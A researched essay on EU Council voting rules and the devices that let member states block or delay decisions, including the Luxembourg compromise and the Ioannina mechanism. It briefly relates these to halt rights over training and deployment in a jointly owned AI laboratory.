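# Emergency brakes, the Luxembourg compromise and the Ioannina mechanism: how EU members stop or delay collective decisions, and what this suggests for halt rights in a joint AI laboratory

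## How the Council of the EU votes and what it means to stop a decision

The European Union (EU) adopts most of its laws by majority vote, so a government can lose a vote and still have to apply the result. But the EU's treaties and political customs give a single member state, or a group too small to win a vote, several ways to stop or slow a decision. In a few fields, one government can use an emergency brake to suspend a draft law and send it to the heads of government. The Luxembourg compromise, which came out of a dispute in 1966, is an informal understanding that the majority will not outvote a state on a very important national interest. The Ioannina mechanism lets a group somewhat smaller than a blocking minority keep the talks going. These are all exceptions to the ordinary voting rules, which this section explains first.

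### From proposal to vote

Under the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020), the European Commission has a near monopoly on proposing laws. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its members may not take instructions from any government. The Council of the European Union ("the Council") consists of one minister from each of the 27 member states, who casts that state's vote. It passes laws jointly with the elected European Parliament. The European Council is a separate body that brings together the heads of state or government. It sets the EU's general direction, has no legislative function and normally decides by consensus.

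Ministers visit Brussels only for meetings, and their ambassadors do much of the bargaining in between. The ambassadors' committee, Coreper, has two formations, one for ambassadors and one for their deputies, and each usually meets at least once a week. Specialised working parties of national officials prepare its work. Coreper has no power to adopt anything. Ministers can reopen any agreement it reaches, as EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)* points out, though they often confirm it.

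The EU's ban on Russian gas went through all these stages. On 17 June 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state, to end the imports by 1 January 2028. The Council's energy working party examined the text on eleven days between 18 June and 30 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Denmark, which then held the presidency, the six-month turn at chairing the Council, put a compromise text to Coreper on 8 October. A few delegations still had complaints, so Denmark adjusted the text again. For instance, it added a duty on the Commission to help states find other suppliers and clarified that a price change under an existing indexation clause would not count as amending a contract.

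Energy ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 20 October, though Hungary refused to support it. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025) record that Italy welcomed the inclusion of many of its requests but still objected to the paperwork for importers of gas from certain countries other than Russia. According to *End of Russian gas imports to the EU* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission reached a deal on 3 December, in their third round of talks. Parliament approved the text two weeks later by 500 votes to 120, with 32 abstentions.

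Only the Council's own vote remained. On 21 January, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a paper for the ambassadors, proposed that ministers adopt the law as an "A" item, which they approve without debate, "with Hungary and Slovakia voting against and Bulgaria abstaining". The ambassadors' committee, Coreper, agreed on 23 January. Ministers adopted the law on 26 January, at a General Affairs meeting rather than an energy one. Those three states voted as the paper had set out, and the other 24 voted in favour. A government that wanted to stop the ban had needed to find allies months earlier, while the text was still being negotiated.

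### Majorities and blocking minorities

When the Council acts on a Commission proposal, a qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way, according to its explanatory page *Qualified majority*. When the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, at least 72% of member states (20 of 27) must vote in favour, and the population threshold stays the same.

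Opponents can therefore block an ordinary Commission proposal by number or by population. Any 13 states can block it, because they leave only 14 in favour. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the EU's population. If only three states oppose the proposal, it passes even if its supporters represent less than 65% of the population.

For 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the EU's population at 452,162,974 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933, so a coalition that blocks by population must represent more than 158,257,041 people.

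| States not voting in favour | Number | Population | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Hungary, Austria, Belgium | 5 | 158,890,770 | 35.14% | Blocks |
| France, Italy, Hungary, Austria, Czechia | 5 | 157,911,743 | 34.92% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 211,773,445 | 46.84% | Fails |
| The thirteen smallest states | 13 | 43,310,369 | 9.58% | Blocks |

The first two coalitions differ only in that Czechia replaces Belgium. The second therefore has just under a million fewer people and falls about 345,000 short of a blocking minority. Adding Malta, the smallest member with 574,250 inhabitants, would close the gap. The three largest states have almost half the population but cannot block alone, because the treaty requires a fourth member, which could also be Malta. The thirteen smallest states can block with less than a tenth of the population.

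In the vote on the gas ban, Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria together represented 4.74% of the EU's population. They were one state short of the minimum of four needed to block it, and about 30 percentage points short on population.

### Unanimity, abstention and the choice of legal basis

Hungary could have blocked the ban alone if it had been a sanction, because the Council must act unanimously in fields that governments regard as sensitive. These include most of foreign policy, the harmonisation of indirect taxes and the admission of new members. In those fields each state has what the Council of the EU's *Voting system* calls a "veto right". Ministers must also agree unanimously to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

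The Commission based the gas ban on the treaty articles on trade and energy, where a qualified majority is enough. Hungary's formal statement on the vote, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the ban a "de facto sanction" and argued that ministers could have adopted it only under the sanctions articles, which would have given Hungary a veto. The Commission answered that sanctions are temporary instruments of foreign policy, while this law pursued trade and energy aims and would be permanent. France voted for the ban, but its statement said the regulation should remain an exception and insisted that sanctions stay the normal route for restrictive measures against other countries. The legal basis of a proposal can therefore decide whether one government can stop it.

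An abstention has opposite effects under the two voting rules. For a qualified majority, the treaty counts supporters as a share of all the members, including those who abstain. An abstention therefore adds nothing to the 15 states or to the 65%, and affects the result in the same way as a vote against. Bulgaria's abstention on gas had the effect of a third vote against, but it was politically milder because Bulgaria supported the aim of the law and wanted better protection for companies with long-term pipeline contracts.

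Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that when the Council must decide unanimously, abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not block the decision (European Union, 2016). A government that merely dislikes a foreign policy decision can therefore abstain and let it through, but has to vote against it openly to stop it.

### Five powers that go by the name of veto

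Politicians and journalists use the word "veto" loosely, for powers that differ a good deal in who holds them and how long they last.

In the strict sense, the power to stop a decision is the power to prevent it. Under unanimity, a single state has this power for as long as it objects, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone that its reasons are good. A blocking minority can also prevent a decision, but its members have to stay united, and the other side can try to win one of them over with a concession. In the table's first example, a concession to Belgium alone would be enough to break the blocking minority.

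Suspending a decision for a fixed time is a weaker power. Under the treaty, an emergency brake stops the ordinary procedure for up to four months while the European Council discusses the matter. The value of such a right depends on what a state must show to use it and what happens when the time runs out. The gas regulation also allows a suspension after adoption. *EU agrees on complete ban of Russian gas imports by 2027* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EU can lift the import ban for up to four weeks if a serious threat to supply arises in one or more states. Hungary's statement argued that the conditions were so strict that the clause would probably never apply in practice.

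A group can also force more discussion. CVCE, a Luxembourg documentation centre on European integration, says that under the Ioannina mechanism the Council postpones the vote and looks for a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time. The majority can still vote in the end, but the objectors gain time and perhaps a concession from colleagues who would rather not wait.

Some arrangements let a state stay out while the others proceed. In foreign policy, a government that abstains can make a formal declaration that frees it from applying the decision. It must still accept that the decision commits the Union, and it must not work against it. In enhanced cooperation, where at least nine states adopt a law that binds only themselves, the other states may join the discussion but have no vote. An ordinary abstention gives no exemption, so Bulgaria, which abstained on the gas ban, still has to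 apply it.

Finally, a government may refuse to carry out a Council decision, though EU law gives it no right to do so. A state that has lost a vote can lawfully ask the Court of Justice to annul the law, but it must comply in the meantime. Hungary and Slovakia both challenged the gas ban in court. In *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported on 11 November that their cases had been pending for more than six months.

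A member state that has no veto over a decision can sometimes keep it from taking effect on its own territory by openly refusing to carry it out. In September 2015 a qualified majority voted to move asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia and Romania. Hungary took in nobody under the scheme. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2020 that Hungary, Poland and Czechia had broken their obligations, but the scheme had expired in 2017.

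### The default when ministers do not agree

If a draft law fails, the existing law stays in force. If the gas regulation had failed in January 2026, companies could have kept buying Russian gas, except where sanctions already forbade it. Hungary and Slovakia would have got most of what they wanted without persuading the Council to adopt anything. The power to block a decision therefore favours governments that prefer the existing rules and is of little use to a government that wants to change them.

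A veto has the opposite effect when a measure expires unless governments renew it. EU sanctions on Russia need unanimous renewal every six months, as Hoisch and Norways (2026) noted in a report on the gas vote for S&P Global, a market data company. A single state can therefore end restrictions already in place by refusing to renew them. The Council also needs unanimity to impose sanctions, but a refusal at that stage prevents the restrictions from taking effect.

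This helps explain why the choice of legal basis for the gas ban mattered so much. Sanctions adopted in October 2025 already prohibited imports of Russian liquefied natural gas under long-term contracts from January 2027, but one government could later have ended that prohibition by blocking its renewal. The regulation repeated the prohibition in permanent form. A government that wants to end it now needs a Commission proposal, a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's agreement, unless the Court annuls the law first.

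People designing joint AI laboratories, which several states would own and run together, face similar choices. Such a laboratory would train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, in continuous computations lasting weeks or months. Deploying a finished model would be a separate decision. Some proposals would let a single member stop training but require many members to approve deployment, so in both cases disagreement would keep the new model from being used. A right to stop training would interrupt work already under way, whereas most of the EU's devices act on a decision that the Council has yet to take. The EU's experience is relevant to these designers because its governments have held powers to stop one another for decades and have had to decide when to use them.

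## The Luxembourg compromise of 1966 and the informal veto

The Luxembourg compromise, the oldest device by which one government could stop a majority, has never been part of the treaties. It dates from January 1966, when the six members of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, ended a French boycott by writing down what they disagreed about. For the next two decades, governments acted as if that document gave each of them a veto. Scholars still disagree about whether any of it survives.

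### The crisis of 1965

The Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, gave the members twelve years to build a common market, in three stages of four years. During the first two stages, the Council took many of its decisions unanimously. When the third stage began on 1 January 1966, ministers were to start voting by majority on matters such as grain prices, trade agreements and the movement of capital. Luuk van Middelaar's *Spanning the River* (2008) argues that the crisis was really about this transition, although it broke out over farm funding.

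The French president, Charles de Gaulle, held that a foreign majority had no way to compel an unwilling nation. He also worried about the common agricultural policy, which supported farmers with common funds. France had gained a great deal from it, and after 1965 the other states could vote to change it. CVCE gives this worry as the reason for the boycott.

The governments had promised to replace the temporary arrangement for financing the policy when it ran out at the end of June 1965. In March the Commission, under its German president Walter Hallstein, proposed a three-part package. A European fund would gradually take over all payments to farmers. Import duties would go straight into the Community's budget instead of to national treasuries. The European Parliament, then made up of national parliamentarians, would gain a decisive say over spending, because the Council would need the votes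 of five of the six states to reverse any of Parliament's budget amendments that the Commission backed. Hallstein announced the package to Parliament before the governments had received it, which annoyed them, especially the French government.

France wanted the first part without the other two. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, chaired the ministers' meeting of 28 to 30 June because France held the presidency, and he insisted on settling farm finance by the deadline. Italy, Germany and the Netherlands refused to separate the three parts. Their parliaments were pressing for budget powers at European level, and the three governments did not want to give France its farm money for nothing. Many of those present expected Couve to follow custom by stopping the clock at midnight and bargaining until there was a deal. Instead the meeting broke up, and at two in the morning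 Couve told the press that a serious crisis had begun.

Within a week France had recalled its permanent representative and stopped attending the Council. This "empty chair" boycott lasted until the end of January. The French were formally in the right about the missed deadline, but Couve revealed years later that a month before the clash he and de Gaulle had discussed how to profit from it. De Gaulle privately called the finance dispute an "unexpected pretext". By October Couve was telling the National Assembly that a farm deal would no longer be enough and that France wanted a "comprehensive revision" of the treaty.

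The other governments, soon called the Five, kept the Council running. They met on 13 July, declared the session valid and continued with routine business, and France consented in writing to their decisions. They postponed major decisions. In October they announced that any solution had to stay within the existing treaties, and they signed a secret declaration that the founding treaty was not to change, which they showed to the French. They also offered France a special Council meeting without the Commission.

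French voters then weakened de Gaulle's position. The main farmers' federation feared for its members' subsidies and called for a vote against him in the presidential election of December 1965. De Gaulle took only 44% in the first round. Before the second, which he won with more than 55%, he let it be known that France would accept the invitation.

### The text of January 1966

Ministers of all six states met in Luxembourg on 17–18 and 28–29 January. France wanted a guarantee that no state would be outvoted on a matter of vital national importance. The other five were willing to try hard for agreement in such cases but would not give up the majority vote the treaty allowed. The Belgian minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, suggested limiting the search for agreement to three rounds of negotiation, but the French minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, refused.

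They put both positions into one document. It covers cases where the Council may decide by majority on a Commission proposal and "very important interests" of one or more members are at stake. The first paragraph states what the Five were prepared to promise, that ministers "will endeavour, within a reasonable time, to reach solutions" that all of them can adopt. The second states a view held only by the French delegation, that in these cases "the discussion must be continued until unanimous agreement is reached".

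The two sentences differ only on when discussion may end. The Five considered themselves free to vote once a reasonable time had passed. On the French view, discussion must continue until every state agrees, so any state with a very important interest at stake has a veto. The ministers did not try to reconcile the two positions. In the third paragraph, all six delegations "note that there is a divergence of views on what should be done" if complete agreement proves impossible. In the fourth, they agree that this need not prevent the Community from resuming its work.

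The document therefore records a disagreement and creates no right. The ministers did not amend the treaty, as the Five told their parliaments. A workable right would also need a definition of vital interest and a provision for arbitration. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* points out that the ministers supplied neither, so each state was left to judge its own case.

De Gaulle nevertheless told the French government that supranationalism had disappeared. A senior Dutch official said that five partners had established that the sixth would violate the treaty. Robert Marjolin, one of the two French members of the Commission during the crisis, wrote in his memoirs that the Five could instead have voted by majority and taken France to the Court of Justice for refusing to apply the result. He thought this conceivable but absurd, because the Community would have collapsed.

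Scholars disagree about what kind of rule, if any, the compromise created. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986* lists a political arrangement, international law, European law and a form of customary law as the candidates. According to Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise*, neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice ever recognised the arrangement. *Informal Decision Making in the European Community under the Luxembourg Compromise* (2025), an archival history subtitled "The Law That Never Was", treats it as an uncodified "rule of the game".

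Van Middelaar traces the veto to what governments did afterwards. The first time France pleaded a vital interest against a majority, the others gave way. The Five had agreed among themselves never to invoke the text, but they soon made the same plea. On his account, precedent turned a unilateral French announcement into a constitutional convention that every member could use, without any change in the law.

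### How one state could stop a vote

Under the treaty, France could not have blocked a Commission proposal alone. In 1966 France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17. If only France opposed a proposal, the other members had 13 votes. If Luxembourg joined France, the remaining four still had the 12 they needed. To block a proposal, France needed the support of another member with at least two votes, such as Belgium or the Netherlands.

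A government that lacked the votes to block a proposal could still stop it through the informal veto. Its minister told the Council that a very important interest was at stake and asked for the discussion to continue. Often the minister in the chair then did not call a vote, and the proposal remained pending. If the chair did intend to call a vote, governments with no objection of their own could withhold their votes to form a blocking minority in support of the one that objected.

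*Not dead yet* (2017), an editorial in the European Constitutional Law Review signed JHR and TB, describes this as an informal commitment among a limited group of states, including France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece, to support one another almost automatically. The arrangement could work without the other members' acceptance, as long as the group had enough votes to block and its members believed that the interest was really vital.

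In the years after 1966, ministers took almost every decision unanimously, even when no vital interest was at stake. One objection often halted a discussion, and hundreds of Commission proposals never reached a decision. The Belgian diplomat Jean De Ruyt, whose figures van Middelaar reproduces, put the number of Council votes at between six and ten from 1966 to 1974, about 35 from 1975 to 1979 and about 90 from 1980 to 1984. The growing readiness to vote affected how fast laws passed, since Koenig and Schulz (1997) found that proposals open to a qualified majority took less time to become law.

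### The missing records

Van Middelaar writes that governments invoked the compromise "perhaps ten times in fifteen years", which would cover the period to about 1981. The article gives no source for the figure, and it can't have come from an official register. In February 1999 the British minister Joyce Quin told Parliament that neither the government nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records of such occasions (Hansard, 1999). She could list only Britain's own invocations, in July 1978 and May 1982.

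Invocations of the compromise would be difficult to count even with good records. In June 1982 an MP asked for a list of all official invocations since January 1979. Douglas Hurd, then a Foreign Office minister, replied that ministers had often put off decisions because one or more states opposed them, but that it was not possible to distinguish clearly between formal and tacit uses of the compromise (Hansard, 1982). Lynda Chalker later gave the same answer almost word for word (Hansard, 1986).

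A delegation that objected firmly rarely had to mention Luxembourg, because the others knew it could invoke the compromise. Van Middelaar's figure of ten is therefore best taken as a rough guess at the number of explicit pleas. CVCE says that states invoked the compromise "frequently", sometimes over minor issues, which is consistent with few explicit pleas if it includes the tacit ones.

### Britain and Germany, 1978 to 1985

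Britain first invoked the Luxembourg compromise in July 1978, and succeeded. Its agriculture and fisheries minister told the Council that Britain could not accept a majority decision on fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands because they affected a fundamental national interest. Germany, which held the presidency, did not press for a vote, as Baroness Symons later told the House of Lords (Hansard).

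The second attempt failed. Hansard (1982) shows that by the middle of May 1982 every other state had dropped its reservations about that year's farm prices. Britain still objected to particular items, such as the levy on milk producers and some cereal prices. Its general objection was to the size of its contribution to the Community budget, and it would not approve the package until its partners had agreed to adjust that contribution.

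On 18 May the British minister, Peter Walker, cited important national interests and asked for the talks to continue. The Belgian presidency called a vote anyway. Britain, Denmark and Greece protested, but the other seven states adopted the package. Under the weights of the time, the seven held 45 of the 63 votes, exactly the number required for a qualified majority. A refusal by any one of them, even Luxembourg with its two votes, would have blocked the package.

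France and Ireland would normally have provided that help. *Not dead yet* explains that they declined because the British interest did not relate to the substance of the decision. Édith Cresson, the French agriculture minister, said afterwards that France had not abandoned the compromise, but that its purpose could never be to let one state "paralyse the functioning of the Community".

The British case was stronger than this suggests. Walker told the House of Commons the next day that the price increases would themselves add about £120 million a year to Britain's budget contributions (Hansard, 1982). All ten governments had also agreed earlier to settle farm prices and the budget in parallel. But Walker admitted that Britain agreed with substantial parts of the package, which made it hard to present the prices as a threat to the country.

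Walker accused the seven of having "destroyed" the Luxembourg compromise, but he confirmed that they had passed the measures legally and that these would become law throughout the Community that night. When an MP demanded that Britain stop paying into the budget, Walker refused to promise that it would. Although the British government felt cheated of its veto, it regarded the loss as a breach of custom and obeyed the law.

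Walker said that until then the Community had accepted each government's own view of its national interest. From May 1982 a state also had to persuade its allies that the interest was serious and that it concerned the decision under discussion. This made it much harder to use the veto as leverage in a separate dispute.

The next case came in 1985, when Germany, which had always opposed the veto in principle, invoked the French paragraph of the 1966 text and blocked a decision on farm prices. Van Middelaar reports that people close to the institutions regard this as the last successful use.

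By then the French position had shifted. In May 1984 President François Mitterrand told the European Parliament that the Community could not govern itself like the old Polish Diet, in which any member could block a decision, and proposed limiting the veto to specific cases. The Single European Act, a treaty revision that took effect in July 1987, extended majority voting to much of the legislation for the single market. Later that month the Council changed its rules of procedure so that the chair had to call a vote whenever a majority of ministers asked for one. A sympathetic chair could no longer protect an objector by not calling a vote, so the objector needed a blocking minority.

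### Pleas and threats after 1987

British and French politicians continued to claim the veto. Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons in 1986 that as a last resort it remained "untouched and unaffected" by the new treaty, and the French prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, said much the same in 1992. In 1993 France publicly threatened to block a European position in trade negotiations with the United States. The following year the British prime minister, John Major, defended the new Ioannina deal on voting in the Council. In a speech in the John Major Archive, he named two remedies if the other member states broke their word, a legal challenge and then the Luxembourg compromise.

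Governments were more careful about using the veto. In 1992 and 1993 Britain wanted to stop two directives, on working hours and parental leave. It considered invoking a vital interest but decided that this might backfire, so it challenged the directives in the Court of Justice instead. Van Middelaar concludes that by then even the British and French governments feared that a veto would damage more interests than it protected.

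The best evidence that the veto still worked after 1987 comes from 1999. *Not dead yet*, an editorial that takes its cases from a 2011 University of Amsterdam study by Thomas Beukers, reports that Britain blocked a directive giving artists a share of the price when their work is resold. In the same year, France and Britain supported Spain in opposing a directive on air safety. The editorial treats both as cases in which other states helped a government that had a vital interest at stake. The EU adopted a resale directive in 2001, so Britain only delayed the law.

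The editorial's third example, Poland's strong opposition to the reform of the EU sugar market in 2005, is weaker evidence. The editorial refers only to the "dynamics" of that opposition and does not claim that Poland stopped the reform or that its allies withheld their votes.

In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the Commission. The European Council can nominate a president by qualified majority, and Cameron was about to lose the vote, so he informally asked colleagues whether a plea of vital interest would succeed. François Hollande, the French president, answered publicly on 26 June. He said that choosing a Commission president "is not a choice which, for a country, determines its future". A choice that did would justify the veto inherited from the Luxembourg compromise, he said, but this was only a discussion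 about the next president.

Cameron failed, as Britain had in 1982, because France did not believe that a very important British interest was at stake. But Hollande still spoke of the veto as one France would honour in a more serious case.

### The dispute over whether the veto survives

In a 1993 article on the life and death of the compromise, Anthony Teasdale linked its end to the general acceptance of majority voting after the Single European Act. Rudolf Streinz, a German lawyer who wrote a book on the compromise in 1984, concluded in the 2016 edition of a European law textbook that the compromise was obsolete because the treaties had absorbed it in the form of emergency brakes and the Ioannina mechanism.

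Van Middelaar similarly argues that the veto had successors rather than withering away. One is the European Council, where a minister facing defeat can hope that the head of government will win a concession. The article dates the end of the veto to 29 March 1994, when foreign ministers meeting at Ioannina settled a dispute over the size of the blocking minority. The argument is that governments would not fight over how many votes it takes to block a law unless they had accepted that laws are decided by vote.

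The editorialists reply that a government can accept majority voting as the rule and still expect an exception in an extreme case. They argue that the Single European Act ended the habit of unanimity on everything and returned the veto to the narrow scope described in the 1966 text. Van Middelaar largely agrees for the years up to 1993, when governments still spoke of a last resort that they hardly dared to use. They disagree mainly about the period since then, where the evidence is the two files from 1999, the doubtful Polish case and Hollande's remark.

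Germany's Federal Constitutional Court referred to the compromise in June 2016, in the *Gauweiler* case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The court held that the German government and parliament must protect citizens from EU acts that exceed the Union's powers or violate Germany's constitutional identity. The judges listed veto rights and "an appeal to the Luxembourg Compromise" among the means available to the government in EU votes. They cited Streinz's 1984 book, although Streinz by then considered the compromise obsolete. Matthias Ruffert, another German lawyer, called the reference a Eurosceptic fossil with no legal significance today.

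The ruling is poor evidence that the veto still works, because a German court can oblige the German government to plead a vital interest but can't oblige France or Spain to withhold a vote. The ruling does give a future German government a reason to try the veto, and lets it tell its partners that it has no choice.

### Decisions that the Union cannot enforce

The editorial's main argument, which does not depend on the number of recorded cases, is that a lawful decision also needs people to accept it and someone to carry it out. Voters mostly follow politics within their own country, so they accept EU decisions largely because national politicians defend them. National authorities also carry out most of these decisions. If a government refuses, the Commission can take it to court and the judges can impose fines, but the Union has no police or army to send if the government ignores them. A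 majority that wants its decisions to take effect therefore has to consider whether the outvoted governments can and will apply them.

Governments had seen the difficulty from the start. Couve once asked a French deputy who would face the German farmers if the Council set grain prices against Germany's will. In September 2016 the Belgian prime minister, Charles Michel, left a meeting of EU leaders with the impression that they now understood they could not impose a decision on a colleague who could not defend it in parliament. The leaders still had in mind the previous year's vote on relocating asylum seekers, after which several of the outvoted states refused to apply the decision.

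This is a good reason for a majority to be careful, but it doesn't prove that a veto exists. None of the states that lost the relocation vote appealed to the Luxembourg compromise. The editorial suggests that the eastern members had joined too late for the veto to be part of their political thinking, but its own example of Poland and sugar counts against this.

The British defeat of 1982 also counts against a general rule, since Britain pleaded an important interest, was outvoted and complied. The type of decision probably matters, because an unwilling state has far more power over a decision that depends on its active help. Farm price regulations became law in every member state without further action by national governments, whereas a refugee scheme needs a government to admit people and house them.

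### France and the Mercosur vote of 2026

Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 removed one of the two states on which the veto had mainly depended. The editorial had left open what this would mean for the group. The five remaining states it names, France, Spain, Greece, Denmark and Ireland, now have about 31% of the EU's population. Blocking a Commission proposal takes more than 35%, so even if all five honoured the old commitment, they would still need a fairly large ally.

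France would have benefited from such a group in January 2026. The EU had negotiated a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, and French farmers feared the competition. The Commission split off the trade provisions into an interim agreement, which needed only a qualified majority in the Council and the European Parliament's approval. The French parliament opposed the split because it removed the requirement of unanimity, according to the French Sénat, and France and several other states tried to build a blocking minority. A year earlier, a French deputy had echoed the language of 1966 by counting food sovereignty among France's "vital interests", in a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 30 janvier 2025* (2025).

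On 8 January 2026, European Newsroom (2026) reported that France would join Ireland, Poland and Hungary in opposing the agreement. These four states have little more than a quarter of the EU's population. The Council approved the signature the next day (European Commission, 2026), and the two sides signed the agreement in Paraguay on 17 January.

It is unclear whether French ministers also invoked the Luxembourg compromise in private, because nobody keeps a register of its use. If they did, they failed to block a decision on agriculture, the subject over which France had begun its boycott in 1965. Spain and Denmark, which the editorial listed among the states that had supported the veto, did not join the opponents.

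## The Ioannina compromise of 1994 and its Lisbon successor

In March 1994, foreign ministers meeting in Ioannina, Greece, agreed to give a minority slightly too small to block a decision the right to further discussion. The agreement lapsed in 2004. Poland obtained a new version during the Lisbon Treaty negotiations of 2007. That version is still in force and is much easier to trigger than the original.

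### The quarrel over 23 and 27 votes

At the start of 1994 the EU's twelve members had 76 weighted votes. A qualified majority required 54, so 23 votes could block a decision. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were due to join, which would raise the total to 90. If the threshold stayed at about 71% of the votes, it would rise to 64, and opponents would need 27 votes to block a decision.

Britain and Spain wanted to keep the blocking threshold at 23 votes. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1994), the Northern Irish MP John Hume asked what had changed, since 23 votes of the old total and 27 of the new one were both 30%. The prime minister, John Major, replied that the states needed for a block had represented 30% of the Community's population when Britain joined, and would represent more than 40% if the threshold rose to 27. Small states had more votes per head than large ones, so each enlargement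 that brought in small countries weakened the large ones.

Major's main worry was social law. Britain believed the Commission had misused a treaty article on health and safety, which allowed majority voting, to regulate working hours. Spain's case was weaker. González Saquero's *La mayoría cualificada en el Consejo de la UE* recounts that Spain first said the southern states had to be able to block decisions together. But Spain, Italy, Portugal and Greece had 28 votes between them, enough to block a decision even under the new rule. Spain then argued that it would be undemocratic to outvote states with 28% of the EU's population.

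The two governments threatened to veto the enlargement, which needed unanimity. The other members could concede little, because the European Parliament also had to approve the new members and opposed a lower threshold for blocking. Crocodile's *The new « Luxembourg compromise »* (1994) described the ministers' task as squaring the circle.

They raised the number to 27 and attached a duty to negotiate. The twelve governments' declaration, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission press release on the Ioannina Declaration* (1994), set the majority at 64 votes and promised to review the whole voting system in 1996. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1994) sets out the duty. If states with 23 to 26 votes opposed a decision, the Council would "do all in its power", within a reasonable time and without missing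 any legal deadline, to find a solution that could win at least 68 votes.

A solution with 68 of the 90 votes would leave at most 22 against it, so the target was exactly the majority that Britain had wanted to make compulsory. Under the Ioannina compromise, the Council would aim for that majority, but a proposal with 64 votes could still pass in the end.

These figures never applied, because Norwegian voters rejected membership in November 1994. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1995) replaced 26 with 25 and 68 with 65.

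| | Agreed in March 1994, with Norway | In force from January 1995, without Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 90 | 87 |
| Qualified majority | 64 | 62 |
| Votes needed to block | 27 | 26 |
| Opposing votes that triggered the duty | 23 to 26 | 23 to 25 |
| Votes the Council had to aim for | 68 | 65 |

Later accounts often mix up the March 1994 wording and the final text. González Saquero prints the March wording as final, and *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) combines the range of 23 to 25 votes from one version with the target of 68 from the other.

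In London the deal looked like a defeat. Major had to explain why a blocking minority of 27 votes was acceptable a week after he had resisted it, and one of his own MPs called on him to stand aside. He stressed that the duty to negotiate had no time limit and that Britain could enforce it in the Court of Justice. The Labour leader, John Smith, asked whether a simple majority of states could end the delay at any time by demanding a vote, as the Council's rules of procedure allowed. Major replied that Britain would certainly go to court if they tried.

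### The uses of 1995 and 1996

Britain was the first to use the compromise, in October 1995. Agriculture ministers were considering a scheme that would let governments compensate farmers who had lost income because another member's currency had fallen. France had asked for the scheme and had two aid programmes ready. Britain, Italy and Sweden thought the text too loose, but their 24 votes were two short of a blocking minority.

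The British minister, Douglas Hogg, invoked the Ioannina decision. He told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1995) that this obliged the Council to seek a text that could win at least 65 votes. The Commission then amended its proposal so that governments would have to reduce or cancel the payments if the currency recovered. Sweden switched to supporting the scheme, Britain abstained and Italy voted against. Britain and Italy together held only 20 votes, so the scheme received 67, two more than the target.

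All this happened in one two-day meeting. European Voice (1995), a Brussels weekly, reported temporary chaos and irritated colleagues. The French minister, Philippe Vasseur, said he had thought the compromise "was meant for matters of general importance". British officials called the change significant, but others told the paper that it was mainly cosmetic, because the Commission would have prevented overcompensation anyway. Hogg admitted that it didn't go as far as Britain wanted. The invocation won over one state and produced a modest safeguard, but it didn't stop the scheme.

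The other recorded use came at the Telecommunications Council of 18 December 1996, during talks on how far to open postal services to competition. González Saquero lists Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Denmark as the minority, with 25 votes between them, one short of a block. A British minister said in an answer recorded in Hansard (1997) that Britain invoked the agreement "successfully" to secure improvements and then supported the compromise, while the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland voted against it. The minister didn't identify the improvements. The final text let governments reserve advertising mail and cross-border mail for their national post offices for the time being, with a decision on further opening due by January 2000.

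González Saquero counts these two cases as the only formal invocations. He also cites research by Fiona Hayes-Renshaw and Helen Wallace, two specialists on the Council, on three cases in which a minority was large enough to use its right but did not. These cases concerned Greek aid for transporting fruit and vegetables, a transport agreement with Switzerland, and subsidies for shipbuilding.

DW's *The Ioannina Compromise* (2007) gave a different account, citing unnamed experts who knew of only one attempt to invoke the compromise, a failed one over Portuguese sardines. The British answers are better evidence because ministers who had attended the meetings gave them within weeks.

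### What Poland asked for in 2007

The compromise was due to last until governments next amended the treaties, but they later extended it until the next enlargement. Sources differ on whether it lapsed in May 2004, when ten countries joined, or that November, when new voting weights took effect.

Those weights had strongly favoured Poland, which had 27 votes to Germany's 29 despite having less than half as many people. The double majority of states and population now in force ended this advantage. Antonakakis and colleagues measure the loss with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a state's vote would decide the outcome across all possible combinations of votes. Poland's share of voting power fell from 7.42% to 5.69%, while Germany's rose from 7.78% to 10.24%.

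At Poland's insistence, governments had already attached a new Ioannina mechanism to the Constitutional Treaty of 2004, which never took effect. When they began reworking that treaty into the Lisbon Treaty, Germany held the presidency and wanted to keep its voting system unchanged. Poland threatened to veto the reform unless the others agreed to renegotiate that system. It proposed giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, which would have narrowed Germany's lead over Poland in voting power, but the others refused.

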